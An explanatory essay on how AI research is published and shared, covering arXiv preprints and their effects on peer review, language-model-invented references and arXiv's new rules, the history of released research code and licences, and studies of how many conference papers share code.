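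Adam is one of the most widely used methods for adjusting a neural network's weights during training. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba posted the paper in December 2014, presented it at ICLR the following May, and had reached version nine by January 2017. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed that the paper's proof that Adam settles on a good answer was wrong. The mistake had remained through peer review and nine versions, despite thousands of readers. Adam works well in practice, so few people had a reason to recheck the proof.

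The preprint mainly let Kingma and Ba reach readers sooner. NeurIPS authors submit in May and present in December, so without preprints a result would reach most of the field seven months after submission, and a rejection would add several more months. The preprint also gave their claim a public date and was free to read.

A preprint's date does not always show when the work was finished, because researchers who fear that someone will beat them to a result can quickly post a half-finished paper and fill in the experiments later. Conferences have tried to reduce some of the pressure to post early. ICLR's guidance to reviewers has excused authors for not comparing their work with papers published in the previous four months, or for not knowing about papers that exist only on arXiv. The researcher who posts first still gets the credit, but a competitor does not lose her place at the conference.

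Since preprints aren't peer reviewed, readers rely on what they can see, such as the authors' names and employers, which favours people who are already well known. Preprints can also be revised after they are cited. A number quoted from version one may be wrong for version four, and most citations don't give the version.

### Does early posting bring citations or acceptance?

In *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, Sergey Feldman, Kyle Lo and Waleed Ammar (2018) studied arXiv papers that leading computer science conferences had accepted. They compared papers posted before the authors heard of the acceptance with papers posted afterwards. They controlled for the conference, the time on arXiv and the authors' standing, measured by h-index (an author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). The papers posted before acceptance received 65 percent more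 citations in the following year.

Feldman, Lo and Ammar said plainly that this was not a causal finding. People who think their work is important have more reason to post it at once, and the h-index describes an author's past work, which may be a poor guide to the current paper. The gap is large enough that some of it may well come from the extra publicity, but this kind of comparison can't show how much.

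Acceptance is harder to study because a reviewer who has seen the preprint knows who wrote the paper, and there is good evidence that this affects recommendations. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. Each of about 500 submissions went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Among reviewers who saw the names, having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63, and having an author at a top company multiplied them by 2.10.

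Preprints can reveal to reviewers who wrote a paper. In *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at ICML 2021 and at an economics and computing conference. More than a third said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing, and the true share is probably higher because reviewers are not supposed to do this. Among preprints they had not been assigned, ICML reviewers had come across about 11 percent of those from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7 percent of the others. Preprints therefore spread the names of well-known institutions a little further, but most reviewers had never seen most papers.

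In *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether posting a paper early affects its acceptance, using submissions to ICLR from 2018 to 2022. Authors chose when to post, so the early papers might simply have been better. The researchers first adjusted for topic and author characteristics. They then used later citations to remove differences in quality that they couldn't measure. They reasoned that a good paper is more likely to be both accepted and cited, but that posting it a few weeks sooner should not itself affect later citations. On that assumption, any remaining link between early posting and citations must come from quality, and they could subtract the same influence from the link between early posting and acceptance.

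The remaining effect was small at most, and it did not differ significantly between well-cited and little-cited authors or between higher-ranked and lower-ranked institutions. This is the best evidence on the question, but it assumes that early posting does not itself bring any of the extra citations, which Feldman, Lo and Ammar's result calls into question. If early posting does bring some of them, Elazar and colleagues subtracted too much and understated the effect on acceptance. This problem affects the comparison between groups of authors less, unless early posting brings much more attention to some groups than to others.

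Conference organisers had to make rules about preprints long before any of these results appeared. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language processing, chose the strictest. From 2018 its authors could not post a preprint under their own names from one month before the submission deadline until the decision. This protected the anonymity of papers finished at the last minute, but people who finished earlier could still post before the window opened. The rule was hardest on students who needed to show their work to employers, and on anyone worried about a competitor at a company that didn't submit to the society's conferences. The society abandoned it in January 2024. For several years CVPR let authors post preprints but not publicise them on social media during review. NeurIPS allows preprints and asks reviewers not to try to identify the authors.

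Those looser rules seem about right on current evidence. Authors' names clearly sway reviewers who are shown them, but most reviewers don't come across the preprint by accident, and a ban delays every author by months. A reviewer who searches for the title can get around any of these policies.

### Invented references

Large language models have created a problem for preprint servers that Pollack and Ginsparg did not face. A model can produce a passable manuscript in minutes, and it may invent a source when it lacks a suitable one, an error that researchers call hallucination. The ICLR chairs found invented references in submissions to their 2026 conference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), by Zhao, Wang and colleagues including Ginsparg, tries to count invented references across science.

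A team gathered about 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Three are preprint servers, and the fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed journal articles in medicine and biology. A program looked up each reference's title in two large catalogues and found 95.1 percent. A language model then set aside references to things like news articles and corrected titles that the program had misread. The team searched Google Scholar for the remaining references.

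A test like this always rejects some real references because the source is obscure or the title is mangled. The failure rate was steady until late 2022, then rose, steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues counted only the increase over the earlier rate as hallucination. Their method can't identify any particular reference as fake, but it avoids counting ordinary mistakes as hallucinations, provided the rate of those mistakes hasn't changed.

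| Collection | Main subjects | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine, biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Papers on arXiv had about 30 references each, so 0.39 percent means one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. If the August trend held until December, the four collections received 146,932 invented references in 2025. That figure is probably too low, because the test passes any reference whose title is real. The test also misses cases where an author cites a real paper for a claim that isn't in it. Zhao and colleagues think this error is more common, and it is much harder for a program to find.

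The invented references were thinly spread. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references, up to a tenth of the list, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most of these papers look like ordinary work by people who used some references a chatbot suggested and didn't check them. Within arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of machine writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). Senior researchers on the affected arXiv papers had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than comparable researchers, but had largely caught up by 2025.

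When an invented reference did name a real researcher, that researcher tended to be already prominent, with 58 percent more citations than those named in real references. This resembles what Merton called the Matthew effect, in which credit goes to people who already have it, and the models seem to have learned it from the literature.

Zhao and colleagues also had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. These contained invented references at about 4.5 times the rate of accepted papers, but the moderators still let through an estimated 78.8 percent of all invented references. Moderators don't audit reference lists, so this reflects the scope of their job more than how well they do it. Journals are supposed to check more carefully, but they did not do much better. The team compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions,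 and 85.3 percent of those references were still there. Some now have their own entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, and an author who looks one up may conclude that it exists.

### arXiv's new rules

arXiv's moderators had meanwhile begun to restrict what people could post. On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced, in *Attention Authors* (2025), that its computer science section would take review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder reported that authors must supply proof of acceptance and that a paper without it will probably be rejected. arXiv blamed the volume. Submissions had grown everywhere, but HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes its explanation that the growth was "particularly pronounced" in computer science.

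The rule makes sense for surveys, which are the easiest kind of paper to fake because a language model can summarise a hundred abstracts without running an experiment. But it also hurts honest authors. A good survey is most useful while its subject is new, and an author who has to wait for a journal loses those months and the early publication date. For these two kinds of computer science paper, arXiv is no longer a preprint server, because it accepts them only after peer review.

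In January 2026 arXiv tightened its endorsement rules. Before then, first-time contributors usually needed only an e-mail address at a university or research institute. Now they generally need an established author in the field to vouch for them. The audit suggests that the change targets roughly the right people, since authors with short publication records were the most likely to cite papers that don't exist. But it also makes it harder for capable outsiders who don't know an endorser to post on arXiv, and it does nothing about experienced authors who don't check their references.

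The third change, in May 2026, covers everyone. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that authors would face a one-year ban if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the model, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Authors may still use language models, although 404 Media reported the announcement as a ban for "AI slop". Dietterich based the penalty on a code of conduct rule that makes every author responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). After the ban, arXiv will accept an offender's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

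Research-integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The audit supports their doubt. If each offending paper on arXiv had three invented references, the August 2025 estimate would mean more than a thousand offending papers a month, and most papers have several authors. Somebody would also have to confirm each case by hand, as the ICLR chairs did. arXiv will more likely catch a few flagrant cases and hope that the threat of a one-year ban persuades other authors to check their references. The audit's data end in August 2025, before any of the three rules, so they can't show whether the threat has worked.

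## Code released alongside papers

Preprint servers distribute a paper's text, but a reader who wants to rerun its experiment also needs the code. AI researchers now often post their code on a public website along with the paper. Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, found code for 27.6 percent of NeurIPS papers in 2016 and for more than 60 percent from 2019 onward.

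### What a release contains

A code release is usually a folder made up mostly of training and inference code, but the smaller files can save other researchers just as much work.

| Part | What is in it | What it spares the next researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The program that produces the model from data | Writing the method from a description and guessing at the gaps |
| Inference code | The program that runs the finished model | Working out how to prepare inputs and read outputs |
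| Configuration | The settings for each experiment, such as the size of the network and the length of training | Searching for settings that work |
| Data pointers | Download addresses, and scripts that clean and divide the data | Collecting the data again, or testing on different examples |
| Dependencies | The names and versions of other software the code needs | Finding out which versions work together |
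| Licence | The terms for copying, changing and selling the code | Asking the authors for permission |

Configuration files save the most computing. If a method has four settings and a researcher tries five values of each, testing every combination takes 5⁴, or 625, training runs. Using the values in the released configuration file takes only one.

Authors usually link to the data instead of including it, because the files are large or belong to someone else. The script that splits the data matters as much as the link, because readers can't fairly compare two groups' scores if the groups tested their models on different examples.

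Many releases lack some of these parts. Developers of large models, for instance, often publish weights and inference code without the training code.

### Programs on floppy disks and data by FTP

In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes that revived interest in neural networks. Readers who wanted to try the networks had to program them from the equations. Students in McClelland's class on the subject at Carnegie Mellon prompted him and Rumelhart to write a handbook of exercises, which MIT Press sold in 1988 with the programs on floppy disks. A psychologist with an IBM PC could train a small network in an evening. The disks also held the source code, so a programmer could change how the network learned.

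David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, set up the UCI Machine Learning Repository in 1987 as an FTP archive for machine learning datasets. He started with a few that a fellow student, Jeff Schlimmer, had gathered, and waited until he had at least 25 before publicising the archive, according to UCI (2019). By 3 March 1990 it held 48 databases totalling less than six megabytes (UCI (1990) gives the full inventory). Most came as a file of records and a file explaining them.

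Aha explained in *Summary and List of Correspondents* that the archive was for researchers who wanted to compare their learning programs with published results. If a paper reported 90 percent accuracy on one of the 48 databases, anyone could run a different method on the same records. The shared data made methods much easier to compare, but it couldn't reveal a mistake in the program behind the published figure.

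Chih-Chung Chang and Chih-Jen Lin of National Taiwan University began releasing LIBSVM in 2000. It trains support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. Finding that boundary means solving a large optimisation problem, and LIBSVM spared its users the difficult work of writing a program that does so quickly and accurately.

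Many beginners still got poor results with LIBSVM, so Lin's group wrote a short guide. One example used 3,089 measurements from astrophysics for training and 4,000 for testing. With the default settings, LIBSVM classified 66.9 percent of the test cases correctly. After the group rescaled every kind of measurement to the same range, so that large numbers no longer dominated small ones, accuracy rose to 96.2 percent. A search for better settings raised it only to 96.9 percent. Practitioners knew to rescale their data, but few would have thought to mention it in a paper. By 2010, Chang and Lin had counted more than 250,000 downloads and answered more than 10,000 e-mails from users.

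### The 2007 call for open software

LIBSVM was unusual in having its code released. In *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*, Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007) complained that few machine learning researchers published their programs. They cited an informal survey by the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, in which about a third of the JMLR authors who replied said that the system in their paper was unavailable. They also described a recent dispute in the journal, in which two researchers could not reproduce earlier results on a fast way to train support vector machines, and researchers behind the earlier work blamed the difference on the operating system.

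The sixteen authors thought the lack of shared code was also slowing research. They listed ten refinements to kernel methods, which include support vector machines. Researchers accepted that each one worked, but nobody had published a test of more than three together. Some might have been solving the same problem, in which case their gains would not add up. Testing this would have required all ten in one program, which was too much for one person to write.

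Sonnenburg and colleagues mostly blamed the reward system. The priority rule rewarded ideas but not programs, and programmers had no standard way to get credit for software, since other researchers cited the paper about the method instead. One well-known method had 766 citations on Google Scholar, while the software for it had 78. In biology, where researchers cited published descriptions of software, the paper on one version of BLAST, a program for comparing genetic sequences, had 20,540 citations.

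They also suggested a less flattering reason for withholding code. Researchers testing a new method may give it an unfair advantage, for example by restarting with new random numbers when a run goes badly. A vague description hides this, but anyone who reads the code may find it. Reviewers had accepted similar papers without code, so they didn't ask for it.

Sonnenburg and colleagues were arguing for open software, and they admitted that hard evidence comparing it with proprietary software was very difficult to get. They also addressed the objection that researchers understand a method best by programming it themselves. They agreed only in part, because nobody wants to rewrite a sorting routine to test a learning method. They did not discuss a risk of shared code. Several larger toolboxes of the time, including Weka and Torch, gave access to outside libraries such as LIBSVM, so an error in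 one library could affect results in many papers that appeared to be independent.

*Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007) describes a new section of the Journal of Machine Learning Research for software, which would give programmers a peer-reviewed article that others could cite. Authors would submit their code with a description of up to four pages, and reviewers would judge the code's design and documentation. The idea came from a workshop at NIPS in 2006, where one participant argued that citations bring in money and staff.

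JMLR's *Machine Learning Open Source Software* section is still running and lists articles from 2026, each with a link to its code. Its best-known article, from 2011, describes scikit-learn, a Python collection of standard methods that includes LIBSVM, and researchers have cited it tens of thousands of times. The current rules call for evidence of an active user community and automatic tests that cover nearly all the code (JMLR). These rules suit established tools, but the section has done little for the code behind ordinary papers, which has no users when it first comes out.

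### How one paper's code came to run inside another's

Early researchers who shared neural-network code also found that programs by different people rarely worked together. Frameworks, which are shared libraries for building and training networks, largely solved this by automating the calculus needed for training.

To train a network, a program has to know how the error changes when each weight changes. Suppose a network has a single weight w, which multiplies its input x, and its error is (wx − t)², where t is the right answer. If w is 3, x is 2 and t is 5, the output is 6 and the error is 1. The derivative of the error with respect to w is 2(wx − t)x, which is 4 here. A small increase in w would raise the error by about four times as much, so training should lower w.

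Researchers used to work out such formulas by hand for every new design and then program them. This was slow, and algebra mistakes were easy to miss because they might only make the network learn a little worse. A framework has a rule for each basic operation. It records the operations the program used, here a multiplication, a subtraction and a squaring, and applies their rules in reverse order. The squaring contributes 2 × 1 = 2, the subtraction leaves that unchanged, and the multiplication by x doubles it to 4.

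A researcher using a framework only has to program the forward calculation, because the framework computes the gradients. This also lets her put a component from someone else's paper in the middle of her own network and train the two together.

Torch, which Ronan Collobert, Samy Bengio and Johnny Mariéthoz described in 2002, and Theano, which Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal presented in 2010, were early examples of released research code. Yangqing Jia, a doctoral student at Berkeley, released Caffe in 2013. Its users could describe a network in a text file without programming, and could download other people's trained weights from a page called the Model Zoo. Ross Girshick and his colleagues, also at Berkeley, used Caffe to adapt a network that classified whole photographs so that it could find the objects inside them.

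Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch in early 2017. In Theano and the first version of TensorFlow, users had to define the whole calculation before running any of it, which made mistakes hard to trace. PyTorch recorded the operations as the program ran, as the Japanese framework Chainer already did, so researchers could use ordinary loops and inspect intermediate values. By 2019, PyTorch was more common than TensorFlow in papers at the main conferences.

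Code written for one framework doesn't run inside another, and frameworks go out of use. The Montreal group that built Theano ended major development of it in 2017, and TensorFlow 2 broke many programs written for TensorFlow 1. Someone who downloads code from a 2016 paper may therefore spend longer getting the right old software working than reading about the method.

### The Transformer, from preprint to library

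Eight researchers, most of them at Google, posted *Attention Is All You Need* on arXiv on 12 June 2017. They proposed the Transformer, a neural network that translated text using a calculation called attention. For each word, the network scores how relevant every other word is, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the words' numerical representations. The researchers divided the scores by 8, the square root of the length of the vectors they compared, because large scores would give nearly all the weight to one word and make training difficult.

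"Attention Is All You Need" reported that its network scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best. The score is on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches human ones. The largest version of the network trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. Readers could judge the comparison from the preprint and program the network themselves, as several volunteers soon did, but if their version scored only 25, they could not tell why.

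The training code for "Attention Is All You Need" was in Tensor2Tensor, a TensorFlow library that Google announced a week after the paper appeared. A user typed a command naming a dataset, a model and a set of settings, and the library could download the data, prepare it and start training. Anyone with suitable hardware could try to reproduce the results or test the effect of changing one setting. Martin Popel and Ondřej Bojar of Charles University in Prague ran such experiments on English-to-Czech translation, and in spring 2018 published advice on settings such as batch size and learning rate.

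As Google's programmers kept improving the library, its default settings came to differ from the paper's. The published network adds a layer's input to its output and then normalises the result, meaning it rescales the numbers to a standard range. Later defaults normalised the input first, which tends to make training more stable. Someone who ran the newest code without choosing the old settings was therefore training a slightly different network from the one in the paper.

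Tensor2Tensor was also hard to learn from, because it supported many models and tasks, and the Transformer's calculations were spread across a large codebase. In April 2018 Alexander Rush of Harvard published *The Annotated Transformer*, which reprinted most of the paper with working PyTorch code below each passage, about 400 lines in all. A student could read a formula, run the few lines that computed it and change them, without access to Google's machines. Rush's version was evidence that a researcher outside Google could rebuild the network, although he could consult Google's code as well as the paper.

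These users still had to train a network before they could do anything useful with it. That changed in 2018, when Google published the code and weights for BERT, a Transformer its researchers had trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles. Google's code was written in TensorFlow. Within weeks Hugging Face, then a start-up making a chatbot app, released a PyTorch version that loaded the same weights, after checking that its outputs matched the original's apart from rounding.

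The company added other models and in 2019 renamed the library Transformers. With a line or two of code, a user could download a model's weights, settings and vocabulary by name, then train it a little further on their own examples, such as customer complaints sorted by subject. Training BERT from scratch had taken Google about four days on 4 to 16 of its specialised processors, but adapting it took a few hours on one graphics card. Far more people could build on the research, and most never needed to read the paper or check how Google had trained the model.

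### Licences and patents

Putting code on a website doesn't give other people the right to use it. Copyright belongs to the author or her employer, so without a licence others may read the code but generally can't put it in their own products. Sonnenburg and colleagues compared the common open-source licences for researchers who just wanted to release a program. The table below follows their comparison and adds version 3 of the GPL and LGPL.

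| Licence | May a company put the code in a closed product? | Must distributors publish their changes? | Does it include an explicit patent licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, BSD | Yes | No | No |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mozilla (MPL) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GNU Lesser (LGPL) | Under conditions | Yes | Only in version 3 |
| GNU General (GPL) | No | Yes | Only in version 3 |

The GPL requires anyone who distributes a program built on the code to release the whole program on the same terms. Researchers who don't want companies to take their work private may like this, but it also puts companies off. Sonnenburg and colleagues doubted that the companies built on SPICE, a circuit simulator, would have existed if its code had been under such a licence, and equally doubted that Linux would have attracted thousands of contributors under the BSD licence. A program's owner can also release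 it under the GPL and sell it to companies on other terms. Some open licences have conflicting conditions, so nobody may legally combine code released under one with code released under another.

Copyright protects the text of a program, so a person who writes new code for the same method doesn't infringe the copyright, but may still infringe a patent on the method. Under Apache 2.0, each contributor gives users a free licence to any of its patents that its contribution would necessarily infringe. A user who sues anyone for patent infringement over the software loses that licence.

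Google filed for a patent on the Transformer design in May 2017, shortly before posting the preprint, and received it in 2019. Google's implementation, Tensor2Tensor, is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users a patent licence covering Google's contributions to the code. Alexander Rush released his own implementation under the MIT licence, which doesn't mention patents, and he couldn't have licensed a patent he didn't own. In principle, copying Google's code was therefore legally safer than writing a new version from the published description. Most researchers ignored the issue and kept publishing their own versions.

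Some releases that look open don't meet the usual definition of open source, which rules out restrictions on who may use the software or for what purpose. Licences that allow only academic or non-commercial use don't qualify. Neither does the licence for Meta's Llama 2 model, which requires companies to get Meta's permission if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released.

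### Finding the code for a paper

In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers mostly put programs on their own web pages, which disappeared as easily as departmental FTP servers. Most now use GitHub, a site that opened in 2008 and has belonged to Microsoft since 2018. Anyone can copy a project there, suggest a correction or report a problem in public. GitHub also keeps a project's earlier versions and gives each one an identifier, so an author can cite the exact code used for a table. Few do, so readers who follow the link in a paper usually get the latest version.

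Readers also need to know that the code exists. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started Papers with Code in 2018 to match papers with code, including re-implementations by others. The site also ranked the reported scores on each standard test. It joined Facebook's AI group in 2019, and from 2020 arXiv displayed its links beside the papers.

Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025 and redirected its address to GitHub. Copies of the database survived, and Hugging Face set up a page of popular papers with links to code, but this did not replace the site's rankings. Links printed in the papers still worked, but readers lost an up-to-date index of code released after a paper or written by someone else. Researchers who study code sharing also lost a tool. Zhou and colleagues, for example, had used the site to look up NeurIPS papers in which they found no GitHub address.

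### Hugging Face and Nvidia

Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing weights. A model's page there usually has a description and a licence along with the files, and the Transformers library downloads from the site by default. The site had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). In that announcement, on 3 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that his company, the largest maker of AI chips, had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

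Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that users would not need Nvidia chips to build on the platform or deploy through it. They would still choose their own frameworks and cloud providers. He set no end date for these promises, but he named no outside body to enforce them. Nvidia could keep them all and still favour its own products, for example by making new features work first on its chips or listing its own models more prominently. It has published more than 500 models on the site, so it competes with many of the companies that would depend on it for distribution.

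Open licences give users some protection. The Transformers library is under Apache 2.0, so anyone could copy it and keep developing it without Nvidia. The Hugging Face website would be harder to replace. A rival could copy many of the models, but many programs fetch weights from Hugging Face by name, and the owners of those programs would have to change them one by one.

US Justice Department staff have also asked whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would let it capture a basic distribution point for AI, according to two people quoted in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps to run supercomputers. Some AI specialists worried about their access to that software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open. Such questions are routine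 in large mergers and don't mean that the department will sue.

In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and people who had relied on his support for open models wondered whether his successor would share it. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, promised to keep working for open-source AI whoever led Nvidia (Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*). Huang returned after 11 days, and an Nvidia vice president called open models a long-term commitment (Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*).

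Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. On 24 November, *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* (2026) listed the Justice Department's review among the inquiries facing the company. Shivam reports in *AI in 2026* that the price includes up to $1 billion to persuade Hugging Face's employees to stay, and that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

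## How many papers come with code, and what their authors gain

Researchers using different definitions of what counts as coming with code have reported shares of AI papers for 2024 ranging from 20 to 69 percent. A paper may link to a full program, to a page that doesn't open, or to a folder with only a note that says "code coming soon".

### Counts by hand, 2013 to 2018

Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, took 100 papers from each of four conferences, IJCAI in 2013 and 2016 and AAAI in 2014 and 2016, nearly all at random, and kept the 325 that reported experiments. They checked each one for 16 items that someone repeating the work would want, such as the test data, the hardware and the source code. The average paper included about a quarter of them, and no paper included all 16. The scores are low partly because the marking was strict. A paper got credit for its hypothesis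 or research question, for example, only if it explicitly labeled it as such. It is easier to judge whether a paper comes with code, and Matthew Hutson reported in *Science* in 2018 that 6 percent of the papers came with the code for their algorithm.

Researchers in medical imaging shared about as little. In *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers from 2014 to 2018*, Heller, Rickman and colleagues (2019) randomly sampled 100 papers a year that applied machine learning to images from MICCAI, the main conference on computing with medical images. Of the 500 papers, 36 (7.2 percent) came with code. The share rose from 6 percent in 2014 to 9 percent in 2018, but a change of three papers could easily be chance. Patient privacy may explain why new data was released for only 15 of the 309 papers that had any, but it doesn't explain the missing code, which contains no patient data.

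Machine learning papers came with code far more often than papers in robotics or control engineering. Zhou and colleagues found that 49.1 percent of NeurIPS papers had code in 2018. Even in 2021, the last year they covered, the share was about 5 percent at the leading robotics conference and 2.6 percent at the leading control engineering conference. Programs for robots often work only on the authors' own hardware, and control engineers have traditionally published theory, so fewer papers in those fields had a program that others could use.

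### The 2019 NeurIPS programme and the checklists

In 2019 NeurIPS tried to raise the share of its papers that came with code, through a programme run by Joelle Pineau of McGill University and Facebook and several colleagues. The call for papers encouraged authors to submit code, every author had to fill in a checklist on submission, and volunteers could sign up to try to repeat the results of accepted papers. That year 69.7 percent of the papers had code by Zhou and colleagues' count, and 74.4 percent by the organisers' own. Zhou and colleagues searched mainly for GitHub addresses, so they probably missed some code kept elsewhere.

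Other conferences followed. AAAI and IJCAI introduced checklists in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR added an optional reproducibility statement in 2022. The checklists all ask for the settings of the experiments, but they differ on code, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024). AAAI, NeurIPS and ICML ask authors to share the code for both the new method and the experiments. IJCAI's list is much shorter and puts more weight on the computers used. None of these conferences requires authors to share code. NeurIPS reviewers can't reject a paper simply because it has no code, unless the code is the main contribution, as with a new benchmark.

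Zhou and colleagues credited the 2019 programme with much of the rise. In their data, the share had grown by about 11 percentage points a year since 2016, then rose by 20.6 points in one year, so something beyond the existing trend probably contributed in 2019.

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, disagree that checklists generally make reporting improve faster. They used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. Among the papers that reported experiments, the share mentioning a link to code rose from 13 to 69 percent. They then fitted separate trend lines to the years before and after each conference introduced its checklist. At NeurIPS, the share with code grew by 5.0 percentage points a year before and 4.9 after. They did the same for six other items, including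 the data and the hardware. Growth sped up in only 15 of the 35 combinations of item and conference, about as many as chance would produce.

Their test compares the slopes of the lines, though, so it can't detect a one-off jump. If a conference's share grew by five points a year, jumped by twenty when the checklist arrived and then went back to growing by five, the slopes before and after would be identical. Zhou and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in 2019. Both findings can be right if the programme brought a burst of releases without changing the long-run trend. It's also hard to separate a checklist's effect from everything else that happened in the same year, and authors who dislike a conference's rules can submit elsewhere.

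Coakley and colleagues did find that reporting of one item, the description of the hardware, grew faster than before at every conference. At NeurIPS its growth rose from 0.8 to 11.7 points a year. Naming the graphics processor takes one sentence, while preparing code for others to use can take days, so it makes sense that a form would do more to increase hardware descriptions than code releases.

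### What was behind the links in 55,377 papers

Coakley and colleagues used a language model that read only plain text, so they couldn't check whether the code was still there, as Gundersen and Kjensmo had. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, checked whether code could be downloaded for 55,377 papers from CVPR, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), covering 2021 to 2025. Their program extracted every web address from each paper, and a language model picked the one most likely to lead to the authors' code. The program then tried to download the repository, meaning the project's folder on a site such as GitHub. When the download worked, the language model searched the files for training code, code for testing the finished model, and weights. The team adjusted the model's instructions until its answers matched human judgement on 100 papers,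 and they think the remaining errors slightly overstate how much code there is.

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 8,967 papers in 2024. A language model found a likely code link in 83 percent of them, 62 percent had a repository that opened, and 49 percent had one with training or test code. Another team searched only the abstracts of papers from the same three conferences and found code for 20 percent.

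Hicsonmez and colleagues reported that code sharing had recently declined. The table gives the share of all accepted papers that come with training code, recomputed from the counts in the study's appendix. ICCV meets every other year.

| Conference | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 37% | 45% | 43% | 43% | 39% |
| ICCV | 40% | – | 46% | – | 35% |
| ICLR | 47% | 51% | 50% | 49% | 45% |
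| ICML | 30% | 39% | 40% | 40% | 39% |
| NeurIPS | 37% | 37% | 43% | 47% | 36% |

Training code became less common at all five venues in 2025, though barely so at ICML. At ICLR, the team failed to download 119 of that year's papers and so could not search them. Among the ICLR papers they did search, the share with training code fell from 49 to 47 percent.

Hicsonmez and colleagues claimed more broadly that the share of papers with either training or test code had dropped markedly at every conference. Their own counts don't fully support this, because the share slipped at CVPR, ICLR and NeurIPS but rose slightly at ICML, from 43.7 to 44.5 percent. The NeurIPS figure for 2025 may also be wrong, since it implies that 1,210 repositories contained only training code or only test code, against 318 the year before. The next table breaks the change down further.

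| Conference | Repository opened, share of all papers, 2024 → 2025 | Training code, share of repositories that opened | Training or test code, share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 55% → 54% | 79% → 71% | 46% → 44% |
| ICLR | 64% → 66% | 76% → 69% | 52% → 51% |
| ICML | 56% → 58% | 72% → 68% | 44% → 44% |
| NeurIPS | 65% → 57% | 73% → 64% | 51% → 49% |

At CVPR, ICLR and ICML, about as many authors as before published a repository that readers could open, but fewer included the training code. Readers can still run many of these models, but have a harder time checking how the authors trained them.

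NeurIPS is different because far fewer repositories opened. Of the links that the language model took for code, 25 percent failed in 2024 and 41 percent in 2025. This may have more to do with the measurement than with the authors. The program found 684 NeurIPS papers with no web address in 2023 and only two in 2024, probably because NeurIPS authors now have to print the checklist at the end of the paper, and its instructions contain web addresses. With an address in almost every paper, the language model had more chances to pick one that had nothing to do with the authors' code. That mistake hid the code if the paper had any, and otherwise only added a failed link. The counts don't show how often each happened, or why failures jumped in 2025 and not a year earlier.

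If repositories had opened as often at NeurIPS in 2025 as in 2024, and the extra ones had contained training code as often as the rest, about 42 percent of papers would have had training code. By this estimate, the real fall was about 5 points, close to CVPR's, and failed links accounted for the other half of the measured fall.

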